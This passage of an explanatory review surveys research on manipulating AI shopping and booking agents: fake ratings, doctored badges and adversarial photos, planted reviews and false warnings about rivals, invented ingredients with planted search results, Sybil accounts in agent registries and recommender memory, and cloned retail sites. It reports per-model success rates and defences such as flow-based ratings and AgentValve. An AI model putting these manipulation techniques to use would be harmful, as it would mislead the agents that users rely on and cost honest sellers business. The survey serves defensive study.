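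The models chose the option with the hidden note in only 14 of the 6,156 trials, all with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. False numbers worked far better than a concealed command in these trials. An operator who tested only for prompt injection would have concluded that eight of the nine models were safe, although seven of those eight bought the fake. Awards also had little effect. The option with an award accounted for 25 of the 2,915 completed purchases without the fake. But another option on the same shelf had a better rating, and an award might matter more between two hotels with equal scores.

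One person designed the test, the shops were invented and no money changed hands. Manić called the models through a service named OpenRouter rather than through the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps, which may add their own checks. The models also could not look up a shop outside the catalogue. An agent with web search might find no mention elsewhere of a candle shop that supposedly has 39,000 reviews. Because of these limits, 37% is not an estimate of how often deployed agents buy from fraudsters.

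The test may also make Opus 5.5 look safer than it is, because the forgery was so crude. A forger who knew of these results could claim 4.9 stars from 3,000 reviews and cut the price by a fifth. That listing would look to the model much like the honest ones people want it to choose. Opus's 360 refusals are good evidence that it avoids absurd bargains, but little evidence about whether it can recognise a believable false rating.

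Manić put the false rating directly into the catalogue. On a marketplace that calculates ratings itself, a seller would first have to produce the score, for example with fake accounts. A seller can set a very low price without any such preparation. The shop can charge exactly the $6 it advertises and still commit fraud by sending nothing.

### False badges and altered photographs

A seller also chooses the pictures in its listing, and a picture can contain claims that the text does not. Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this alongside their experiments with planted reviews. They showed agents three packs of the same drink, with 8, 12 or 15 cans. The 15-pack was the least popular. They then added false promotional cues to its picture without changing the page's text or layout. In another version, they also gave the 15-pack a low rating.

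| Pack | Original picture, no ratings | False cues, no ratings | False cues, low rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cans | 70.0% | 20.0% | 63.3% |
| 8 cans | 20.0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| 15 cans | 10.0% | 76.7% | 23.3% |

The altered picture raised the 15-pack's share by 67 percentage points. The low rating removed most of that gain, which fits the importance of ratings in the fake-deal test. However, the low rating may have weakened the picture's effect less than it seems. The table has no figures for the original picture with a low rating, and a low rating alone might have pushed the 15-pack below 10%. In that case, the false cues would have raised its share by more than the visible 13 points.

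This result comes from one small experiment on one product, and the three packs differed so little that an agent had few reasons to prefer any of them. A promotional cue would presumably have less influence on a choice between a quiet hotel and a noisy one. However, the attacker only has to edit its own picture and doesn't need to know anything about the model. A filter that checks only the listing's text would not detect the cue.

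The attack depends on how the agent reads the page. An agent that works from screenshots sees whatever the seller has drawn, including a badge that can resemble one the platform awards. The "Overall Pick" badge strongly influenced the agents that Allouah and colleagues tested, so a lookalike is valuable to a seller. An agent that receives only data fields, as in Manić's test, is immune because it never sees the picture, but it also misses any honest information in the photographs, such as a main road outside the window.

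A hotel can deceive an agent with a photograph without drawing anything on it. C could upload a picture of somebody else's courtyard, or generate one. The false picture would then match C's false description, and the agent might treat the match as confirmation, which it shouldn't do because C supplied both.

A subtler method is to alter a photograph so slightly that people barely notice. A model that reads images converts the pixels into a list of numbers. Many tiny pixel changes, each chosen for its effect on those numbers, can together change the model's output a great deal. Huang and colleagues mention a related weakness, in which a neural network makes a confident prediction about an image that resembles random noise.

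Sellers upload their own photographs, so they already have the write access this attack needs. Knowledge of the model is harder to get. An attacker without the weights has to practise on a public image model and hope that the altered photograph also works on the agent, or query the agent many times. The platform may also shrink or compress the photograph, which can destroy a delicate pattern.

A hotel has little reason to subtly alter a photograph to influence an agent as long as a visible false badge works. That could change if platforms begin to read the words in pictures and remove badges they did not award. A subtly altered photograph contains no words for a platform to detect, and a user who opened the listing to check the agent's choice would see an ordinary picture of a room.

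## False warnings about competing options

Hotel C can also win a booking by making its rivals look worse. Suppose C's description falsely states that hotel A has closed for renovation, so the agent rules A out and books the wrong hotel. This is a pure premise attack, because the agent would have been right to reject A if the claim were true.

A false warning can achieve more than false praise. Praise for hotel C has to make it look better than hotel A overall, and A may have a lower price and better reviews. If the agent believes a warning that hotel A is closed or dangerous, those advantages no longer matter. The agent can seldom check the warning, because few listings state that a hotel is still open.

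If a warning discredits only one better option, the agent may switch to hotel B instead of hotel C, so C needs a warning that covers every better option. Researchers have tested warnings that discredit the only rival or the established providers on a page, and a disclaimer that casts doubt on every competitor without naming any.

### The supposedly discontinued package

In the package experiments by Louck and colleagues, the agent saw two entries from a package registry, a public catalogue of installable code, and had to add one package to a project. In one sentence of the description, the attacker falsely claimed that development of the rival package had stopped. In one pair, the registry's own data showed that the rival's latest release was fourteen months newer than the attacker's and that the rival had 69 times as many downloads. The agent acknowledged that the attacker's package was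 older, but chose it because the description called it the maintained successor.

The researchers wrote 24 such pairs for Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust packages. They made three versions of each pair, in which the registry's fields favoured the honest package by a narrow, medium or wide margin, giving 72 decisions in total. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 72, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, chose it in 59. gpt-oss-120b did somewhat better when the evidence for the honest package was stronger. In a larger set of 90 decisions, the published totals imply that it chose the attacker's package 17 times out of 30 when the margin was wide and 49 times out of 60 otherwise.

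Adding a valid digital signature to the attacker's package did not prevent the attack, which still succeeded in 69 of 72 decisions. A valid signature proves that an entry came from its named publisher and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its claims are true. Even so, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the attacker's claim in half of the replies.

Results varied widely between models. Louck and colleagues put the same decisions to thirteen other models, but gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 only 24 each because of the cost. The models chose the attacker's package in 426 of the 840 decisions (50.7%). This slightly overstates the effect of the text, since they made 28 of those choices even when the researchers deleted the descriptions. Excluding those 28 lowers the figure to about 47%.

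The attack never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked on Grok 4.3 in 4% of decisions, on Claude Opus 5 in 42% and on Mistral Nemo in 88%. When the agent had to call an installation tool, GPT-5.5 still chose the honest package in all 72 decisions, while Claude Opus 5 chose the attacker's in 43. A newer or larger model is therefore not necessarily safer. The experiment had no matching set of true warnings, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 detects that the warnings are false or relies only on the registry's fields. An agent that ignored all warnings would resist the attack, but would also ignore an accurate notice that a package had been abandoned.

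### When the agent can check the claim

The same kind of lie was much less effective in a shopping task. Louck and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b to choose products by their star rating, which it could see. False claims about a competing product's condition or origin changed 2 of 59 choices, and claims that disputed what the rating meant changed 4 of 59. But the same model switched products in 52% of the usable scenarios from Louck and colleagues' earlier shopping study, where no field in the listings could contradict the false claim about stock or product lineage.

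Another test on the packages shows that a false sentence can mislead an agent even when the listing contains the fact it needs. Louck and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to choose the package with the more recent release date, unless the registry had marked it as deprecated. The model still chose the package favored by the false sentence in 45 of 72 decisions, compared with none when the sentence was absent. In one reply, the model reported both dates correctly and then chose the older package because the text called it the successor.

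That reply doesn't fit the description of a premise attack as sound reasoning from a false claim. The user had named the rule and the registry's data answered the question, so the agent itself made a mistake. The gap between 62.5% here and 7% in the shop is hard to interpret because the two tests used different models and different tasks. For the hotel request, a lie about A's price would probably be less effective than a lie that A has closed, but the agent may not use the price even when it is visible.

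When the attacker's description attributed the false statement to unnamed third parties instead of asserting it directly, the attack kept 94% of its effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A person might discount a rumour repeated by a competitor more than this model did.

Louck and colleagues wrote all the false sentences themselves, so their success rates don't measure how common the attack is. They also searched 353 pairings of real JavaScript packages and found three in which one publisher made a claim about the other's package, such as that its own package ran faster. None of the three affected which package the agent chose. The sample came from only 177 packages, so it could have missed rare attacks.

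### Invented hazards in travel reviews

A publisher that lies about a rival does so under its own name, and a platform could check whether it has standing to make the claim, but a false review appears to come from a customer. Zendel and colleagues tested such reviews in ten travel services, including diving centres, taxi drivers and food tours. For each service, they wrote 50 requests for a recommendation and gave the model a page of reviews and listings. The attacker wrote a quarter of the reviews. These described a hazard at the established providers, such as a lapsed certification, and recommended an invented company called LocalGems, without addressing an AI or giving it instructions.

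To find out what made the reviews effective, the researchers replaced them with other text in the same position. A trial counted as a success if the model named LocalGems as its first or only choice.

| Planted text | LocalGems chosen |
|---|---|
| Safety hazard | 60.4% |
| Hidden instruction | 66.0% |
| Complaint of ethical misconduct | 8.2% |
| Plain positive review of LocalGems | 6.8% |
| Nothing | 0.7% |

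The false hazards worked nearly as well as instructions adapted from Nestaas and colleagues, and two detectors built to find instructions missed most of the hazards. The false hazard outperformed the misconduct complaint by 23 to 84 percentage points on each of the four models, out of six, used for that comparison. The last two rows cover only three models, so the small difference between the complaint and the plain positive review doesn't mean much.

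### Choice by elimination

An agent can choose LocalGems by comparing the providers and ranking it first, or by eliminating the others. Zendel and colleagues found elimination in 97% to 99% of successful attacks that used hazard reviews on four models, and in 70% to 75% on the other two. They also tested false endorsements from institutions and detailed comparisons that favoured LocalGems. Elimination appeared in at most 64% of successful attacks with endorsements and at most 28% with comparisons.

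The difference between the three kinds of review comes partly from how it was measured. Another language model judged whether each answer had eliminated a provider, and it was told to count only rejections caused by a hazard. It may therefore have recorded no elimination when an agent rejected a provider for lacking an endorsement. A person who relabelled 100 answers agreed with the judge on 90% of them about whether the attack had succeeded, but agreed much less about how the agent had reached its choice.

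The elimination figures are more informative about attackers who want to hurt a rival. In a separate test on three services and three models, the agents rejected an honest provider because of the hazard in 90.9% of answers but chose LocalGems in only 68.4%. In more than a fifth of answers, the false review therefore eliminated an honest business without winning the customer for LocalGems. The difference was clearest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which rejected an honest provider in 90% of these answers but chose LocalGems in 52.7%, so its apparent resistance came largely from avoiding LocalGems rather than from discounting the hazard.

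Eliminating an option is also the right response to a real hazard. A user would want the agent to reject a diving centre with faulty equipment, even if it had the best price. The agent's mistake is to treat a few unsupported reviews as proof, so Zendel and colleagues propose a rule that it must find corroboration before eliminating an option.

### How much of the page the attacker needs

It is a strong assumption that an attacker controls a quarter of the reviews, but the attack may need far fewer. Zendel and colleagues expanded one page about jeep tours to 120 reviews and varied how many were false. LocalGems won 74% of answers with four false reviews and 78% with 32. Each of these figures comes from only 50 answers, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose LocalGems nearly every time however many reviews were false, so Grok 4.3's results are more informative. Grok chose LocalGems in 52% of answers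 with four false reviews and 64% with 32, but less often with 8 and 16 than with four. The number of false reviews therefore had no clear effect between four and 32. A hotel with a hundred genuine reviews might be vulnerable to four false ones if the agent reads them.

Fake upvotes on the false reviews made little difference. Moving the reviews from the top of the page to the middle or bottom reduced success by at most 10 points.

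### Live browsers and retrieval

Zendel and colleagues published a web page of invented operators and asked four commercial browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each attack.

| Browser agent | False hazard | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 100% | 20% |
| Perplexity Comet | 60% | 0% |
| OpenAI Codex browser | 20% | 0% |
| Brave | 100% | 100% |

The trials show that the attack can work on finished products with their own prompts and safeguards. The Edge and Comet differences are too large to be chance. The Codex difference is only four trials out of 20 against none, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Brave's result is hard to interpret because the researchers don't report what it recommends when the page contains no planted reviews, and it might have preferred LocalGems anyway.

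Many other agents first retrieve a few pages from a larger collection. Zendel and colleagues tested this for taxi drivers and jeep tours. Each collection had nine or ten pages, two of which contained false reviews. The BM25 retriever matched keywords, and the dense retriever compared numerical representations of meaning. The fourth column below shows the calculated chance that a random selection of pages would include at least one of the two with false reviews.

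| Retriever | Pages retrieved | Included a page with false reviews | Random selection | LocalGems chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 1 | 59% | 21% | 30% |
| Keyword | 3 | 89% | 56% | 57% |
| Keyword | 5 | 98% | 81% | 50% |
| Dense | 1 | 1% | 21% | 1% |
| Dense | 3 | 5% | 56% | 1% |
| Dense | 5 | 70% | 81% | 31% |

The keyword retriever favoured the attacker's pages, while the dense retriever tended to avoid them. Even with five attacker pages, about half the collection, the dense retriever's rate was 70%, which is lower than random selection would give. Nobody had tuned the reviews for either retriever, so an attacker who tuned them might do better against the dense one.

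When a retrieved page contained false reviews, the agent generally chose LocalGems about half to two thirds of the time, compared with 98% of the time with the researchers' single combined page. The genuine pages retrieved alongside the false reviews evidently helped the agent resist them.

A collection of ten pages is a poor model of the open web, where an attacker's new page competes with thousands of others. But an attacker can instead post on a popular page that accepts comments. Zendel and colleagues cite research in which agents retrieved the same user-written page for up to 48% of the queries on a topic. A few false reviews on such a page could reach many users.

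### A true disclaimer about an invented ingredient

Davidson and colleagues describe an attack that needs no false claim in the listing. The attacker truthfully advertises a product as free of an ingredient that the researchers made up. An agent that doesn't recognise the ingredient looks it up and finds text, planted by the attacker, that links it to serious harm. The agent then prefers the only product advertised as free of it.

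In each trial, an agent ranked seven items, and the fourth carried the disclaimer. The items were beauty products, food supplements, job postings or holiday rentals. For the jobs and rentals, the invented term was an administrative clause, and the planted text described legal risks instead of health risks. The combinations of five invented terms, five planted texts and ten sets of listings gave 250 trials per condition for each model and kind of listing.

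A simulated search tool returned a short passage in the style of an academic abstract instead of real web pages. The passage described the harm and said that products without the disclaimer might still contain the ingredient, so the agent didn't have to work out for itself that the lack of a disclaimer on a competitor's product was suspicious.

The table shows how often the item with the disclaimer reached the top two, averaged over eight models.

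| Kind of listing | Disclaimer only | Disclaimer and planted search result | Planted text in the user's message, before the listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
| Job postings | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Holiday rentals | 41% | 46% | 71% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |

The disclaimer had little effect by itself, so the first column is a rough baseline. The last column is an upper limit rather than a realistic attack, since a stranger can't write in the user's message. The search result raised the average by 5 to 17 points, but the effect differed sharply between models. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable for most kinds of listing. GPT-5.4, the two Grok models and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly ranked the item no higher than without the attack, and sometimes lower.

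A false warning can have a low success rate even without the model recognizing that the warning is false. The OpenAI models mostly left the disclaimer out of their explanations or treated it as awkward writing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite believed the false warning about one supplement, then moved the product from fifth place to last for mentioning such an alarming substance. In the rental listings, several models read the invented clause as a tenant protection and counted its absence against the property.

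Recognising the fabrication didn't reliably protect a model either. When the researchers asked directly whether the planted passage was genuine, seven of the eight models called it fake in at least 98% of trials. But when ranking products, even Claude Opus 4.8 identified the manipulation in at most 10% of its explanations. In one answer, it called the source fabricated and said it would disregard it, but still ranked the product second instead of fifth. The direct question is an imperfect test because the researchers didn't include real abstracts, so a model that called every abstract fake would have scored just as well.

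### Why more searching means more exposure

This attack works only if an agent looks up the invented term, finds the planted text and lets it affect the ranking. Suppose a search finds the text half the time, and the text changes 40% of the choices it reaches. An agent that looks up the term in 20% of requests will make a manipulated choice in 4% of all requests. If it looks up the term in 90% of requests, the figure rises to 18%.

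Davidson and colleagues found that the stronger model in each family searched more than the weaker one, and more reasoning effort usually led to more searching. The Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the planted text influenced most, also searched often. When the search returned nothing, their rankings went back to about the baseline, so the planted text caused the change, not the searching itself. Higher reasoning effort did not make the vulnerable models noticeably more resistant to the text.

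Looking up an unknown ingredient is usually sensible, and the results for a real ingredient would include pages from many authors. But no other pages mention an invented word, so the attacker can write everything the agent finds. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether a real search engine would return the planted pages, though these should be easier to promote than a page about hotels because they have no competition.

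The paper describes its search rates as lower bounds because each agent could search only once. That is true for the prompt it used, which told the agent to take whatever steps it needed to be confident about the products "and any ingredients involved". But a user who just asks for a good moisturiser might trigger fewer searches.

### Why agents can't just distrust unfamiliar words

One remedy is to have the agent ignore ingredients it has never heard of. To test whether models can tell invented terms from real but new ones, Davidson and colleagues collected ingredients and laws that first became public between February and September 2026, after the models' known training cutoffs. They then asked each model to score how real every term seemed from its name alone.

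The separation between the two groups is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen real term a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. Every model scored at least 0.98 on terms that had been familiar for decades. Scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for terms from 2023 and from 0.56 to 0.71 for the new terms, so even the best model would get about three in ten pairs containing a new term wrong.

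An agent that rejected unfamiliar names would often reject real ones, including the name of a newly discovered contaminant that the user ought to avoid. The agent should therefore judge a warning by its source instead. It could believe that an ingredient exists and still refuse to act on a single article from an unfamiliar source.

### Does safety training cause the effect?

Zendel and colleagues argue that false warnings exploit the agent's tendency to avoid harm, and Davidson and colleagues describe models that penalise competing options because they were trained to protect users. If they are right, the training that makes a model cautious also gives attackers a way to control it. This explanation holds only if agents respond more strongly to danger than to other equally relevant bad news, if that response comes from a special caution about harm rather than from ordinary weighing of evidence,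 and if the caution comes from safety training.

The best evidence is the gap between 60.4% for hazards and 8.2% for misconduct, which shows that not every accusation works. But the hazards were also written to be severe, and a traveller probably has more reason to care about dangerous equipment than about a company's ethics. The misconduct control therefore differed from the hazard warnings in severity and relevance, as well as in whether it concerned safety.

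Zendel and colleagues' other reviews make it less likely that danger plays a special role. The table compares false hazards with invented institutional endorsements and with detailed comparisons that favoured LocalGems.

| Model | Detailed comparison | Endorsement | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.5% | 90.7% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.9% | 78.9% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 85.5% | 76.3% | 74.9% |
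| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5% | 75.3% | 74.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.6% | 68.1% | 53.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3% | 4.0% | 22.5% |

On five of the six models, at least one kind of review that reported no danger did better than the one that reported a hazard. (DeepSeek R1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B have identical rates in two columns, which is odd and may be an error.) Perhaps a review needs to make a specific claim that bears on the choice, which the plain positive review did not. The package study also fits this explanation. A discontinued package is inconvenient rather than dangerous, yet Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the option favored by that claim in all 72 decisions.

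Claude Haiku 4.5 is the exception, as it largely resisted endorsements and comparisons but was more vulnerable to hazard warnings. We would expect this if its training had made it unusually cautious about harm. But this is only one model, and it might instead have learned to discount promotional text, which would weaken endorsements and comparisons more than hazard warnings.

Davidson and colleagues' controls show that the planted passage caused the change in ranking. But every passage they tested described a serious harm, so the controls don't show whether a passage about a harmless drawback or an attractive benefit would have had less effect.

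Even if agents do respond specially to danger, safety training may not be the cause. Before that training, models learn from human writing, in which sensible people avoid tour operators with faulty brakes. Davidson and colleagues say their experiments do not separate the effects of this earlier learning from those of later training, and Zendel and colleagues leave open which stage of later training produces the effect. A direct test would give the same pages to versions of one model saved before and after safety training. It should also include equally serious warnings unrelated to safety, such as a report that the company has gone bankrupt and keeps customers' deposits.

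The right fix depends on what causes the effect. If safety training causes it, developers could train models to require better evidence before acting on a reported danger. If the cause is ordinary reasoning from false information, making models less cautious would not stop them from rejecting a package falsely reported as discontinued, and it would leave users less protected when a warning is true.

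## Fake accounts, copied shops and planted web pages

A false report about hotel A is persuasive only if the agent believes a guest wrote it. An agent that knew hotel C's owner had written it would have good reason to ignore it. Many attacks therefore depend on deceiving the agent about who is behind the information. An attacker can use fake accounts to pose as many independent people, copy the shop of a brand that shoppers already trust, or plant a web page that looks like coverage by somebody with nothing to sell.

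Each kind of false identity needs its own check. A platform looking for fake accounts has to work out which accounts belong to the same person, and an agent has to know the real shop's address to recognise a copy. An agent often has nothing to compare a planted page against, because nobody keeps a register of who gains from an article.

### How a few accounts move a rating

Suppose hotel C has 20 genuine reviews that average 4.0 stars. Its owner opens 20 accounts and gives five stars from each, which raises the average to 4.5. If an option has *n* ratings with mean *m*, and *v* is the highest rating allowed, the number of top ratings needed to reach a target *t* is:

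*k* = *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (*v* − *t*), rounded up

C's owner needs three fake accounts to raise its rating by 0.1. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, an increase of that size was enough to double a 10% chance that GPT-4.1 would choose an option. A hotel with the same average but 2,000 reviews would need 223 fake accounts to gain 0.1.

An attacker can lower a good rival's rating with fewer fake reviews than it would need to raise its own. If hotel A has 100 reviews that average 4.6 stars, 20 one-star reviews lower its average to 4.0, and A then needs 180 new five-star reviews to recover. The numbers differ because a one-star review is 3.6 stars below A's original average, while a five-star review is only 0.4 above it.

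A platform could use the median rating instead of the mean, so that a few extreme scores hardly matter. It could also allow one review per account, or ban accounts that lie. These rules work only if accounts are hard or expensive to get. Otherwise, the owner of C can open enough accounts to outnumber the real guests, and can replace any that the platform bans.

### A public registry of AI agents

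ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where AI agents list their services and receive feedback, so that an agent can decide whether to hire one it has never dealt with. The records are stored on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from their launch in early 2026 to 13 May, and found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 pieces of feedback.

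The registry stops an agent's owner from rating that agent, but the owner can open a new wallet (a blockchain account) and rate it from there. A new wallet needs money to pay transaction fees, so Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers who shared the same source.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
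| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect on score, in points | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues measured the effect on scores only for agents that also had feedback from unflagged reviewers. Flagged feedback raised scores on Ethereum but lowered them on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed them on Base. Much of it therefore doesn't look like purchased praise. Some flagged groups moved through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels. The researchers take this as a sign of automated reputation-building, though a service that automatically scores every agent might leave similar traces.

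Shared funding doesn't prove shared ownership either, because one company could supply many unrelated people with their first money. BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, so its 59.2% represents 45 wallets.

There is stronger evidence that manipulation is cheap. Xiong and colleagues set the threshold for trust at a score of 90 out of 100. On every chain, the median agent needed one extra top rating to reach it, and 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer. This is partly because the agents averaged only two to seven ratings each. But more ratings would give little protection, since a thousand fake ones on Base would cost $2.70.

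An attacker can manage with even fewer, because the registry accepts scores outside 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Honest feedback can also distort the average. Some reviewers score out of 5 and others out of 100 under the same label, so a good mark of 4 out of 5 can count as 4 out of 100.

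The standard warns that an unfiltered average is open to Sybil attacks, and it leaves users to decide which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues say the services meant to help with that decision don't exist yet. They did not establish that anyone lost money through a manipulated score, and the sums at stake were small. On Base, the median agent in their payment data had received $0.70. Only 3% to 15% of registrations had both a valid description file and a declared service, so most weren't working agents.

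### A few accounts inside a recommender's memory

Every account has a known weight in an average, but its influence is less predictable in recommenders that keep written memories of users and products, the kind that Hao and colleagues attacked with VirusCascade. A fake customer might buy some popular albums and then the attacker's album. The recommender's language model may then add to the albums' memories a reason people with this taste would like the attacker's album. When a real customer later buys one of the popular albums, the model reads that album's memory and may copy the idea into the customer's memory.

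Hao and colleagues tested whether ideas spread this way by planting four unusual phrases in one simulated user's memory and removing that user after a single round. By the fifth round, at least one of the phrases had appeared in the memories of 38% of the other 100 users, compared with 2% when nobody had planted them.

The full attack used five fake accounts alongside 100 ordinary users, whose purchases came from Amazon data. Each fake account made at most six interactions and posted no reviews. The attacker also rewrote the product's description around themes that make popular products appealing. Each recommender ranked 100 items for each user. The attacker's product reached the top 20 for 38.4% of users, averaged over three recommenders and two kinds of product. The strongest competing attack in each setting averaged 19.9%.

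Hao and colleagues don't report how often the product reached the top 20 without an attack. A random order would put it there for 20% of users. For music, several weaker attacks got it there for less than 5% of users, so the baseline was probably low and VirusCascade's effect large. The film results are less convincing, because in one recommender, fake accounts that behaved at random got the product into the top 20 for 27% of users, compared with 30% for VirusCascade.

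The accounts also needed the new description, at least for music. With the original description, they reached 7% to 10% of users, compared with 37% to 55% for the complete attack. For films, the accounts alone reached 17% to 23%, and the complete attack reached 24% to 38%. All three recommenders ran on GPT-4o mini, a small older model. Even so, the attack shows that a platform can't rely on looking for bursts of five-star reviews, because the accounts only had to shop and didn't need to post reviews.

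### Ratings from a buyer's own payments

Accepting feedback only from paying customers does little to stop false praise, because an owner who pays through fake customers gets most of the money back. It does more to deter false complaints about other shops, because a fake customer can't recover the money spent there.

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, use this difference to build a rating from payment records. They did the work at Circle, the payments company that issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of the payments they studied. Circle stands to gain if such payments become the basis for trust between agents, so an independent test would be valuable.

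Anduin's main idea is a maximum-flow rating. Suppose your agent has paid service P $4 and is considering service Q, which it has never used. Two strangers, X and Y, have paid both services.

| Buyer | Paid to P | Paid to Q |
|---|---|---|
| Your agent | $4 | nothing |
| X | $8 | $8 |
| Y | $1 | $1 |

The five parties can be pictured as points, and each payment as a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid. Q's rating is the largest total flow that can run from your agent to P, then through X and Y to Q. The route through X could carry 8 and the route through Y could carry 1, but only 4 can leave your agent, so Q's rating is 4.

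Now suppose Q has no real customers, and its owner invents a thousand who each pay Q $100. The owner gets this money back and loses only the transaction fees. Q's rating stays at zero because no pipe connects these customers to your agent. To make a connection, the fake customers have to pay P, which keeps the money. The owner must spend $4 at P to get a rating of 4, whether it uses one account or a thousand.

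Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker's rating can't exceed what the attacker has spent at services the buyer already uses. The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of those services and that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker. It therefore doesn't cover a seller who fills small orders honestly to gain a reputation and then cheats on a large one.

The maximum-flow rating is secure but often uninformative. Your agent has spent only $4, so no service can score above 4, and several may tie there. Ties affected 78% of the buyers in the evaluation. Ramji and colleagues offer two looser versions. The summed version gives each stranger a separate copy of your agent's $4 pipe, so X contributes 4 and Y contributes 1, for a rating of 5. The amplified version multiplies the $4 pipe's width by the number of strangers who have paid both services. With two strangers, the pipe can carry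 8, and Q's rating rises to 8.

The researchers collected 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million, that agents made through the x402 protocol between March and August 2026. The median payment was one cent. They calculated ratings from 90 days of payments, then looked at which new service each buyer paid in the following 30 days. The test could use only 813 of the 136,646 buyers, mostly because few of the others bought anything again. The researchers then calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put its own service first, or in the top ten, for all 813 buyers.

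| Rating method | Ranked the buyer's next service first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paying customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of customers shared with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in total. The headline result is that manipulation costs 20% of buyers' spending, but that figure applies only to reaching first place under the amplified version of maximum flow. Under maximum flow itself, the cost is 11%. Amplified flow predicted buyers' choices about as well as counting shared customers did, and it made first place 23 times as expensive to reach.

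The top-ten column may be more relevant for a choosing agent. If search supplies ten options and the agent compares them itself, an attacker needs to get onto the list and can then win with a false description. Getting onto the list costs $1,145 under amplified flow, or 2.8% of the buyers' spending. An attacker can also target a single high-spending buyer. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and first place in its ranking cost $291, which one fraudulent sale might recover.

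The true cost could be even lower if the attacker can use or resell what it buys from honest services.

Anduin also can't help a buyer with no payment history or a service with no customers. This seriously limits its use for hotels, since most people book few of them and seldom have many in common with strangers. And predicting what buyers will pay for next isn't the same as measuring quality. Hotel C has real, paying guests, so its rating could be high no matter how loud its rooms are.

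### Limiting the loss

Another defence limits how much the agent can lose if it trusts the wrong seller. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes a system that decides whether a payment may go through, rather than ranking sellers. Participants extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and a payment needs enough unused trust along a path from the buyer to the seller.

Suppose two honest agents each extend trust worth 10 to a stranger. The stranger then creates four more accounts, which declare that they trust one another with 1,000 each. The honest agents still can't lose more than 20 in total, because every payment to the stranger's group has to use trust that those two agents extended.

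Each payment reserves some of this trust. If the buyer reports that the service was satisfactory, the system releases that trust for later payments. If the buyer complains, the trust is permanently lost. Malicious buyers can therefore attack honest sellers by making false complaints until no trust remains. AgentValve limits the damage by requiring such buyers to have paid honest sellers first and by restricting the length of each path. With a maximum of four steps per path, false complaints can destroy no more than three times what the malicious buyers have paid.

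In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the calculated limit. Since the limit follows from the design, these tests mainly show that the software implements it correctly. It cost about $0.04 to $0.21 to approve a common payment, which is reasonable when booking a hotel room but is at least four times the median x402 payment.

Anduin and AgentValve could work together, since Anduin affects which seller the agent prefers and AgentValve limits the payment. Somebody still has to choose a set of participants known to be honest before AgentValve can start. AgentValve would not stop a first booking at hotel C within the payment limit, but guests' complaints would gradually reduce how much C could receive.

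### Shops that copy a known brand

A criminal who copies a well-known shop gets a reputation without having to build one. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* says the Guardian reported in June 2026 that ChatGPT had directed users to copies of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, based on findings from the scam-detection service Ask Silver. People who ordered from the copies lost money and exposed their payment details. Shah (2026) adds in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* that the sites advertised discounts of up to 80%.

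Russell & Bromley was a convenient brand to copy. It went into administration in January 2026 and became part of another retailer, Next, but shoppers kept looking for its old website. An agent that tried to compare a copy with the original site might have found that the original was no longer in use.

Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that criminals had "poisoned" ChatGPT by planting fake pages in the data it uses. The term can refer to an attack on the text a model learns from or on the pages it retrieves when it answers. According to TechSpot, a ChatGPT spokesperson said the company had removed the sites from its search index. This suggests that ChatGPT found them through search. If so, the criminals needed only a convincing website that appeared in the index.

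Copied shops allow the diverted payment described earlier, in which an agent selects the right boots but pays a criminal because it has the wrong address.

The broadest count of such errors comes from Podqi, the firm whose business is finding fake and infringing sites. Clubic's *Chatbots IA* describes the method. In September 2026, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about each of 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers. It then checked the technical records, redirects and prices of the 4,437 websites cited in the answers. A risky website appeared in 9% of answers overall, with rates of 4% for Gemini, 8% for ChatGPT and 15% for Perplexity.

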